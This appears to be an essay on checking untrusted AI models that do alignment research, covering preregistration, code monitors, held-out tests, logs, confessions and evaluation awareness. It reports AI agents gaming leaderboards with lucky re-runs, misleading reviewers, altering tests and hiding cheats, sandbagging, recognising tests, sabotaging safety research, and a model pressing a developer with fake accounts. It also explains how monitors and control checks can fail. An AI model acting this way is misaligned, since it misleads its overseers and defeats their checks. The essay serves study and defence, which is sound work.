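An agent first read a survey of earlier research and the leaderboard, then chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before training anything. The paper contained no results, but it explained why the method should work, cited at least five earlier works, listed the data sources and settings, and gave the training objective as an equation. It also declared which outside models the method used and that the method used no test data. The system froze the paper under a fixed identifier and later published the same text beside the score.

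Two monitors, at least one of them also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the method before the agent could run it. One read the code and enforced three rules. The method could not train the small model on answers from the agent or another leading model, use test data in any form, or have a larger model generate data. The other compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted a detail needed to repeat the run.

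Approval covered only the exact code the monitors had read, so any edit required a new approval. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and handed over the trained model. A separate evaluator ran that model on the test questions and returned only summary scores. An additional held-out test did not count toward the leaderboard. Its questions belonged to a different user account, and the agents' account had no permission to read them.

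| Step | Failure it prevents | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the paper before training | Changing the explanation to suit the result | A fixed identifier |
| Reviewing the code against three rules | Copying a better model or training on the test | An AI monitor |
| Comparing the paper with the code | Describing one method and running another | An AI monitor |
| Tying approval to the exact code | Changing the code after the review | An evaluator that refuses unapproved code |
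| Scoring by a separate evaluator | Inventing or altering a score | A program outside the agent's control |
| Holding back one test | Tuning the method to the known tests | File permissions |

Only the two monitors have to understand the research. A much weaker checker could enforce the other steps, as long as the agent couldn't break into the machines that run them.

### What the agents achieved

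The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. In the running example, the share of non-deceptive answers rises from 70% to 76%. That is 6 of a possible 30 points, so the method scores 20%.

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five such tests, and the evaluator combined their scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third. The ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving its results on the easy tests and ignoring a hard one.

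The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, and was 82% for deception. In all ten cases, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which methods to examine with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke misbehaviour in another. They hadn't used Petri scores to select any of these methods, so this was a fresh test. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are good reasons to think most of the improvement was real, even though the leaderboard scores were too high.

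In the same study, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven kinds of misbehaviour the researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas.

The rule against damaging general ability was less strict than it sounds. It disqualified a method only if the evaluator could be statistically confident of a decline, and with 200 to 300 questions per test, that took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the small model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. One version of the study claims that the methods preserved general ability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen,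 Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a more cautiously worded version, claims only that they largely preserved it. Before relying on a rule like this, a developer should calculate how large a decline it could miss.

### Cheating and lucky re-runs

After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and scored each part for suspicion from 1 to 5. A single score of 4 or more flagged the attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged records in full. Trying to cheat counted even if the agent failed or later stopped trying.

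This process found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it made training data that imitated the format of a test, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a re-run of a method that already worked well. None became a method that Chen and colleagues reported as their best.

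No method that imitated a test or tried to mislead the reviewer reached a top three. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the monitors stopped such methods, since one could have passed the review and scored badly.

The re-runs are more instructive because they can happen even when every step in the table works perfectly. The paper is accurate, the code matches it, the monitors are right to approve it, and the evaluator reports a real score. But the model can still run the frozen plan many times and keep only the luckiest score.

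Repeating an experiment is good practice if all the results count, so banning re-runs would be a mistake. Instead, the system could detect code it has already approved and rank the method by its average score. Repetition would then make the score more accurate without pushing it upwards. An agent could disguise old code with trivial edits, so the evaluator should also retrain the leading methods several times itself. Chen and colleagues trained a model three times for each human idea, with different random seeds, and doing something similar for every leading method would make a lucky score much less useful.

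### What the low rate of cheating can establish

The researcher and the reviewer were the same model, so this study tests whether a model can police copies of itself, which may share its blind spots, rather than whether a weaker model can check a stronger one. Sonnet 5, which made the first pass through the records, is only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8. They score 156 and 158, respectively, on an index of general capability.

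The 2.4% also excludes any cheating that the monitor missed. If the monitor caught half of all attempts, the total was about 78. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", and that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might manipulate the evaluation itself.

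The study also doesn't show how much cheating the rules prevented. The researchers removed the forum, the literature survey and internet access one at a time to see what each contributed, but they report no test without the monitors. Some agents behave well with less supervision. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two case studies in which people reviewed the agents' raw model calls and code and found no significant reward hacking, although 7 of 11 survey respondents had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or adjust the analysis until it worked. The agents instead dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. A low rate of cheating under strict rules may therefore mean only that the model was unlikely to cheat anyway.

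In a separate experiment, Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. A developer might therefore be able to use a weaker, better understood model as the researcher and rely less on the strongest one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The difference in capability was also small again.

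### An earlier trial with fewer rules

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. They asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as if trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

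Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces, kept important logs elsewhere and scored predictions on a remote server. But the agents didn't have to register a plan, and they could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked. They kept the luckiest of many random variations and built on it, used the server's feedback to learn some hidden answers, and found patterns in the data that let them avoid solving the intended problem. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ways to cheat.

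Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. Limiting submissions is therefore a poor substitute for a final test that was not used during the search.

Later tests suggest that a developer shouldn't expect 0.97 elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but a second method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's production training, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly, which may explain the small gain.

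The August study blocked some of these ways to cheat. Its agents submitted a trained model instead of answers and never saw the test questions, so they had much less opportunity to learn hidden answers from the scores. But Wen and colleagues don't report an overall cheating rate, and the two studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't show how much the additional rules helped.

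Rules can also make research worse. In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that agents did better without a fixed sequence of steps. With one, agents went right into full experiments; without one, they first ran a small test of any doubtful assumption. The August study used a fixed cycle and still got good results, perhaps because each training run took only half an hour. For longer experiments, it would make sense to log all exploration but require a frozen plan only for the run that supports the final claim.

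### Economic theory without a score

The agents in both studies had to improve a numerical score. Economists have tried similar rules on theoretical work, where no program can score the result.

In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to design incentives that would discourage manipulation of university grades. Koren compared a single careful attempt, a pair of models in which OpenAI's Codex attacked Claude's claims, and a team of agents with a reviewer. The resulting protocol has four gates: the proof must mark every gap, a second model must try to refute the claim, a program must check anything that can be calculated, and a reviewer must approve or reject the result. A public list records whatever remains unproved.

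Codex refuted three claims that Koren had initially believed, including one that a property held in every case, when in fact it held only on average. In the team's project, the reviewer rejected a peer-prediction scheme because a grader who always gave the same report would score better than an honest one. The single attempt produced the most polished paper, but only the model that wrote it had checked it. Koren had to sort Codex's real objections from many false ones, so the protocol still depends on an expert. The evidence also comes from only one problem and one operator, and Koren warns that the mathematics in the paper remains unverified.

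In *pAI-Econ-claude*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared a workflow that had nine gates and several human decision points with an ordinary request to the same model. Two evaluators, one human and one AI, judged the papers from five tasks without being told which method had produced them. Both preferred the gated version in four tasks. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average severity of failures was 1.16 with the gated workflow and 1.58 with the ordinary request.

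The largest gain came when the researchers falsely described the US candy market as a monopoly. The ordinary workflow built a model on this claim. In the gated workflow, a check identified the error, and a person confirmed the correction before the work continued. But in the one task where the evaluators preferred the ordinary workflow, the decisive errors remained even though the gates had flagged relevant risks. Gaps in proofs were still the most severe problem overall, and their severity fell only from 2.5 to 2.0. The gated workflow also received more expert help and used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the AI model's usage allowance, so the gates may not account for all of the improvement.

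Zhu and colleagues conclude that a checker without access to the right answer "may diagnose and may not certify". Passing a check means only that the check found no fault of the kind it looks for. Dong, for example, describes preregistered studies that an AI agent designed and ran. In one of them, AI auditors examined the wrong program 384 times while every automated check passed. The checks correctly confirmed that the program was the same in every condition, but not that it was the right one.

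AI agents helped with the design, code and analysis of *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026). The researchers hashed every plan, tested each analysis on data with a known correct result, and had a program compare every reported number with the logs. They credit these automated checks with catching a badly defined statistic and a draft that an agent had silently shortened.

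### Declarations and confessions

The frozen papers in the August study included declarations that the agents had followed the rules, and a monitor could compare these with the code. When a monitor has nothing to compare such declarations with, a developer has to decide how much to trust them.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own violations. After the model answers, it receives a request for a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the original answer, so during training the model can admit to breaking a rule without penalty and can earn a reward for doing so.

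In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. Most of the unconfessed violations came from genuine confusion, for example when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

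OpenAI also trained a model using a weaker judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the judge, so its answers seemed to improve but got worse. The same judge scored its confessions, yet these became more honest, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations. This may be because telling the truth is easier than inventing a coherent story that satisfies a judge. The result is encouraging for the use of weak checkers, but the experiments were small and the explanation may not hold for much more capable models.

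Even a model that was rewarded for confessing in training can have an incentive to hide misconduct in use. If the untrusted model in the running example reports that it trained on the test questions, the developer will reject its method. If the model's goal is to get the method adopted, it therefore has an incentive to hide this. A log that the model can't alter provides evidence whether or not the model confesses, and can also reveal mistakes that the model didn't detect.

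*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) compared declarations with records directly. The coding tasks had faulty tests that no correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, while two other Claude models rarely passed. When asked for a final report, the models admitted to all 55 cheats in the comparison, but Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 during the work, when nobody had asked.

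Asking worked better than applying fixed rules to the protected log. The rules caught only 27 of the 55 cheats, but a judge running on Sonnet 5.5, the model that had committed most of the cheats, caught all 55 when it read the full log. The log also revealed three runs in which an agent had temporarily changed the tests, which the finished files didn't show. Ghosh concludes that the log is the evidence a judge should read.

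These models didn't seem very determined to cheat or to hide it. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, but on only 1 when an added sentence told it not to cheat in its usual way, and on 6 when it was told only that the session was recorded. A developer should state its rules plainly and ask for a declaration every time, because both take little effort. The checker has good reason to investigate or reject the work if the model admits cheating, but should still read the log if the model denies it.

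## What checked output lacks compared with a trusted model

Suppose a developer gives the deception problem to two equally capable models. One is untrusted and must preregister its plan, log every run and submit to checks. The developer has excellent evidence that the other is honest. Both might produce the same training method, which cuts deceptive answers from 150 to 120. But the developer can also ask the honest model what it left out, whether it could have done better and whether it sees any problems with the method, and can believe the answers. With the untrusted model, rules have to replace those answers, and for some of them there is no good replacement.

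### True statements that mislead

A model can mislead a developer without saying anything false, by choosing which results to show. Economists have studied cases where people can hide evidence but can't forge it, which is roughly the position of a model that can't alter its log. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that hiding evidence in such cases may gain them nothing, because the listener assumes that withheld evidence is unfavorable.

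Suppose the untrusted model has tried its method on a second set of questions, and the share of deceptive answers fell by 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 percentage points, all equally likely beforehand. The model can show the result or say nothing, and it chooses whichever makes the checker's estimate of the fall higher. If it always said nothing, the checker would estimate the average, 6 points, so a model with a result of 9 or 12 would get a higher estimate by showing it. Once the checker expects this, it takes silence to mean 0, 3 or 6 and lowers its estimate to 3. A model with a 6 then does better to show it, which lowers the estimate for silence to 1.5, so a model with a 3 shows its result too. Only a model with a 0 gains nothing by showing its result, so the checker correctly takes silence to mean 0.

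The argument fails if the checker doesn't know whether the model has a result to show. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model ran the second test, and a model that didn't run it can't prove that. Out of ten equally likely cases, five have no test and the other five have one of each possible result. If a model with a 0 or a 3 stays silent, the checker gets no result in seven cases. The best estimate is still 6 in five of them, and the results in the other two are 0 and 3, so the average is 33/7, or about 4.7. A model with a 3 therefore gets a higher estimate by staying silent, and the two worst results stay hidden. The checker also underestimates a model that never ran the test, at about 4.7 instead of 6.

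A complete register of runs restores Grossman and Milgrom's result. The register only has to record that the second test took place, not its outcome. If it lists a second test whose result the model hasn't shown, the checker assumes the worst. If it lists no second test, the estimate stays at 6. Making tests routine helps even without a register. If the checker thinks there is a 90% chance that the model ran the test, only a model whose result was 0 gains by hiding it, and the checker's estimate when the model shows no result falls to about 2.1.

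But a register covers only what the model ran. A model that can predict that the second test would go badly may simply not run it. The theory also assumes that the checker knows which subjects the report leaves out. If nobody has wondered whether the method makes the small model more secretive with particular users, nobody will be suspicious when the report doesn't mention it. A model could also disclose everything but put the one alarming run among 4,000 routine ones.

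The developer can prevent skipped tests by making them compulsory. For the other problems, it can require the model to sign an answer to a standing question, such as whether it has any reason, recorded or not, to think that a careful developer would reject the method. An untrusted model can lie, but it then has to make a false statement when it could otherwise have stayed silent, and later evidence may expose the lie. An honest model's answer could serve much of the register's purpose.

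### Choice of question and withheld effort

A model can also follow every rule while working on the wrong thing. The untrusted model could spend a month showing, with perfect logs, that its method works equally well in French, when an honest model might have warned on the first day that the test doesn't cover lies about the small model's own actions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) includes steering a body of research among the tasks that people supervise badly. In its hypothetical research programme, people set the targets at first but later act more like a funding body, evaluating the results of its grants. A funding body can compare only the proposals it receives, so it can't consider research that nobody chose to propose.

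The best way to limit an untrusted model's ability to steer research away from awkward subjects is to separate choosing the questions from answering them. People or a weaker trusted model could choose the questions, or several models could propose them before anyone knows which model will do the work. This removes much of the opportunity for steering, but it also gives up the most capable model's judgment about what is worth studying, which may be the most valuable thing it offers.

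Rules do even less to make the untrusted model try its best. Suppose it knows a method that would reduce the number of deceptive answers to 60 but submits the one that reduces it to 120. Its report is true and passes every check. Holding back like this is called sandbagging, and Carlsmith points out that even a perfect way of telling good research from bad wouldn't prevent it, because a model with its own aims could still withhold good work. How serious the problem is depends on whether a model can hold back on tasks whose results people can check. Perhaps it can't for long, since a developer can keep rewarding better scores in training, but nobody knows how reliably this works.

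The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. As of January 2026, the report had no evidence of models attempting this without being prompted.

A developer can look for withheld effort by giving the same problem to other models. If a weaker trusted model reduces the number of deceptive answers to 100 and the untrusted model only reduces it to 120, the developer has reason to suspect that the untrusted model held back. This works less well for the strongest model, because no other model's result shows how much better it could have done. An honest model might also hold back, but it wouldn't deny it when asked.

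### Research with no test or proof

The running example produces a number, but a developer might also want a strategy for dealing with rival companies, a forecast for 2050, or an argument about what aims a far more capable system would have. This kind of work may have no result to predict, which preregistration requires, and no program to rerun, which re-execution requires.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it, and this division shows how much of alignment research has this problem. The first kind, "number go up" research, includes reducing a model's rate of sycophancy or reward hacking, and all the rules apply to it. The second, normal science, includes the discovery that training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave more widely. Rules can confirm that the experiment happened. People still have to interpret the result, but each interpretation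 predicts the results of further experiments. The third, conceptual research, includes identifying threats that can't yet be tested, clarifying what it means for a system to have goals, and making an overall case that a model is safe. For conceptual research, the checker has little to use except consistency checks and debate.

Carlsmith doesn't count research as conceptual if experiments and mathematics could test it, however much thought it required. By this definition, even Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. Researchers can examine a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed, whereas neuroscientists have only limited access to a brain.

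Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the checkable part can be separated so neatly. They argue that AI agents doing a growing share of alignment research could, even without trying to sabotage it, produce a convincing but disastrously wrong assessment of the next model's safety. The errors would come from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

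One such task is deciding what a test result means. Nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests, and somebody has to judge how relevant they are. Work that looks routine can require similar judgments, as when an agent testing a model for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model does.

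Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find than people's. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can also produce more work than people have time to review carefully. In many sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but after an overoptimistic safety assessment, the developer could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

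Correct findings can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their aims, and there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the results are not evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times higher, even though every paper reported its result correctly. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated, and that debate and similar methods don't yet deal with this satisfactorily.

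A protocol could require every finding to list the assumptions and tools it relies on, so that a program could identify which findings would fail together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, to test how much the studies preserved. These measures would make the evidence easier to review but wouldn't reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed.

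Using a trusted model wouldn't reveal it either. The argument holds even if the agents don't lie, so an honest model could make all the same errors. It would report any doubts it had, which is an advantage over an untrusted model, but it might have no doubts about a subject where its judgment was flawed.

### Cost, delay and rejected truths

Suppose a model does in one day work that would take a research team 100 days, and checking that work takes five more days. The process takes six days in total, which is about 17 times as fast as the team. If the next model is ten times faster but checking still takes five days, the total falls only to 5.1 days, which is still less than 20 times as fast as the team. A trusted model's work would also need checking for honest mistakes, but the developer could decide which checks were worth the delay.

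The delay could be dangerous in itself. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do alignment research because AI may also speed up the development of more capable systems, while human safety researchers remain slow and scarce. A developer in that position will be tempted to drop the slowest checks. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* argues that scientific output is already growing faster than people's ability to check it, and that AI agents will make this much worse.

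The developer can avoid some of the delay by checking work while it continues. Carlsmith suggests that people could evaluate automated research as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem. This suits exploratory experiments, where a mistake wastes a few days of computing, but not a decision to release a model, which may be impossible to reverse.

Rules also reject findings that are true. Coverage is the share of a model's useful work that it can put in a form the rules can check. If coverage is 40% and honest work in that form passes 90% of the time, the developer can rely on only 36% of the useful work. The other 64% may include some of the most useful findings. For example, a model that has read a million conversations might recognise a worrying pattern that it can't define, much as an experienced doctor may suspect an illness before any test confirms it. Some true findings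 of this kind will never lead to a prediction that anyone can test in time.

Warnings need a separate rule. A developer can sensibly reject unproved claims that a method is safe, but rejecting unproved warnings that a method is dangerous could discard the most important thing the model reports. If the developer accepted every warning, though, an untrusted model could block any method. A reasonable compromise is for a plausible warning to pause the release and start an investigation with a fixed budget. The developer would then use the evidence from the investigation to decide whether to proceed.

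### When the capability gap widens

Rules that require the checker to understand the work become less effective as the model gets further ahead of the checker, but rules that only require it to compare, count or recompute remain mostly effective however capable the model becomes.

| Check | What the checker has to do | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run a small program and read the theorem | The proof stays just as reliable, but the theorem may be harder to interpret |
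| Re-execution | Rerun a program and compare the results | Almost none |
| Preregistered prediction | Compare a sealed text with the outcome | Almost none, if the prediction is precise |
| Complete log | Keep all the model's computing on record | Weaker if the model can find flaws in the recording system |
| Cross-examination | Notice contradictions | Weaker, because the model gets better at keeping a false story consistent |
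| Review of the design | Judge whether the experiment answers the question | Much weaker |

Reviewing an experiment's design suffers most. Almost anyone can see that 500 geography questions are a poor test of whether a model lies about its own actions. But a far more capable model might base its experiment on a concept that no person has mastered, and reviewers might then be unable to see a flaw in the design. Bowkis and colleagues expect that the arguments for aligning very capable systems may rely on such concepts. They also point out that more capable models have more ways to misbehave, so researchers have more to test for.

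Even the checks at the top of the table are reliable only when run on a computer the model can't control, since a model that took over the computer could make it report a false match.

A wider capability gap can also increase how much of the model's work can be checked. Turning a long proof into Lean is so tedious that few mathematicians would do it by hand, but AI systems have done it for proofs that run to millions of lines. A more capable model may be able to put more of its other work in checkable form, though it is hard to see how it would do so for a strategy or a forecast for 2050. A developer might do better to use a less capable model for those tasks, if people can still follow its reasoning, and the strongest model for questions that a proof or a rerun can settle.

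### How hard it is to establish trust

The honest model in this comparison came with excellent evidence of its honesty, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to get such evidence for a very capable model.

One approach is to build a deception detector, which would recognise when a model is trying to mislead someone, perhaps from its internal activity. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't yet test one properly because they lack examples they can confidently label as honest or as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

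Misleading behaviour often has a simpler explanation than deliberate deception. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have a theory about what its owner believes, or it may just have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the learned habit becomes the more likely explanation.

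AI models present the same difficulty. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The summaries alone don't show whether the model was planning to conceal what it was doing or had acquired a habit of describing some people harshly.

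Role-play makes labelling even harder. Most models' usual character is an honest assistant, so researchers often invent a fictional situation that encourages lying. This makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or following instructions to play a part. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere may be sincere.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think they would help but not be enough. For example, researchers could label statements a model believes to be false, without judging its intentions, but they would still have to find out what it believes. They could also rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Smith and colleagues think this gives sound labels for current models but may not for later ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends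 in AI Monitorability*, have since found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

Testing a model's behaviour requires no detector, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it. In Anthropic's own audits, 43% of transcripts showed signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in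 which direction.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum author peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work and one task that peralice picked as especially revealing.

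The same author found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most tasks in a wider benchmark. A grading program had marked some of its attempts as cheating, and at first this looked like an error in the program because the model's account of its work was so convincing. Closer inspection showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. A developer who trusted the model because it seemed honest could easily have believed the account, but a rule requiring the report to be checked against the code would have exposed the mismatch.

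Better behaviour in tests is therefore hard to interpret. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because the models recognised that they were being tested.

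A failed test can be a good reason to distrust a model, even though a passed test is a weaker reason to trust it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

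*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell such tests from real use. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because of the model's ability to tell tests from real use. Evidence about one model also may not predict the next one's behavior well. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share this tendency.

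For now, the realistic alternative to an untrusted model under strict rules is a model that the developer trusts on doubtful evidence and checks less. If that trust is misplaced, everything the model has produced becomes suspect. A gap in the rules can also do great harm, but once someone finds it, the developer can use the records to see which results it affected.

### Using checked work to build trusted models

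Carlsmith hopes developers can use work they can check to make other work trustworthy. Large numbers of AI systems would first do experimental alignment research, which people can evaluate fairly well. Much of that research would test ways of supervising AI on questions where somebody knows the answer. For example, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. The developer could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them. To test forecasting, the developer could ask a model trained only on older text to predict events that have since happened.

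Researchers could also study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. If people can grade problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result gives some indication of how the model will behave on level 3. Carlsmith acknowledges that a scheming model could behave well at the levels people can grade and badly at the next. He thinks using scheming models for research at all would be very dangerous, and could be justified only as a temporary measure, with strong checks on their output, until the research made it possible to rule scheming out.

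Bowkis and colleagues worry that errors in the checked work would carry over into the models built with it. In the programme they describe, each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. If the agents invent a flawed measure of safety, all the later research that tries to improve that measure inherits the flaw. A model that passes because of the flaw then helps to assess its successor. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of missing something serious, the chance that at least one of ten assessments did so would be about 40%. In practice, one bad assessment would probably make the next more likely to be bad.

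Good records would limit this damage, because researchers who discovered a flaw in a measure could reanalyse the logged data. But they wouldn't find the flaw from the logs alone, and they might find it only after the developer had released the model.

Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree largely about how much conceptual judgment people must exercise before they can trust an AI system with conceptual research. Carlsmith accepts that any case for trusting such a system is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, but is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues consider this step one of the tasks on which human judgment is least reliable. Carlsmith's view is more plausible for systems about as good as the best human researchers, the essay's subject, and less reassuring about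 later generations.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a body of research and another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. A developer that tried this on its own protocol would learn what share of the planted errors its checks caught and which types they missed, but much less about errors that neither team had thought of.
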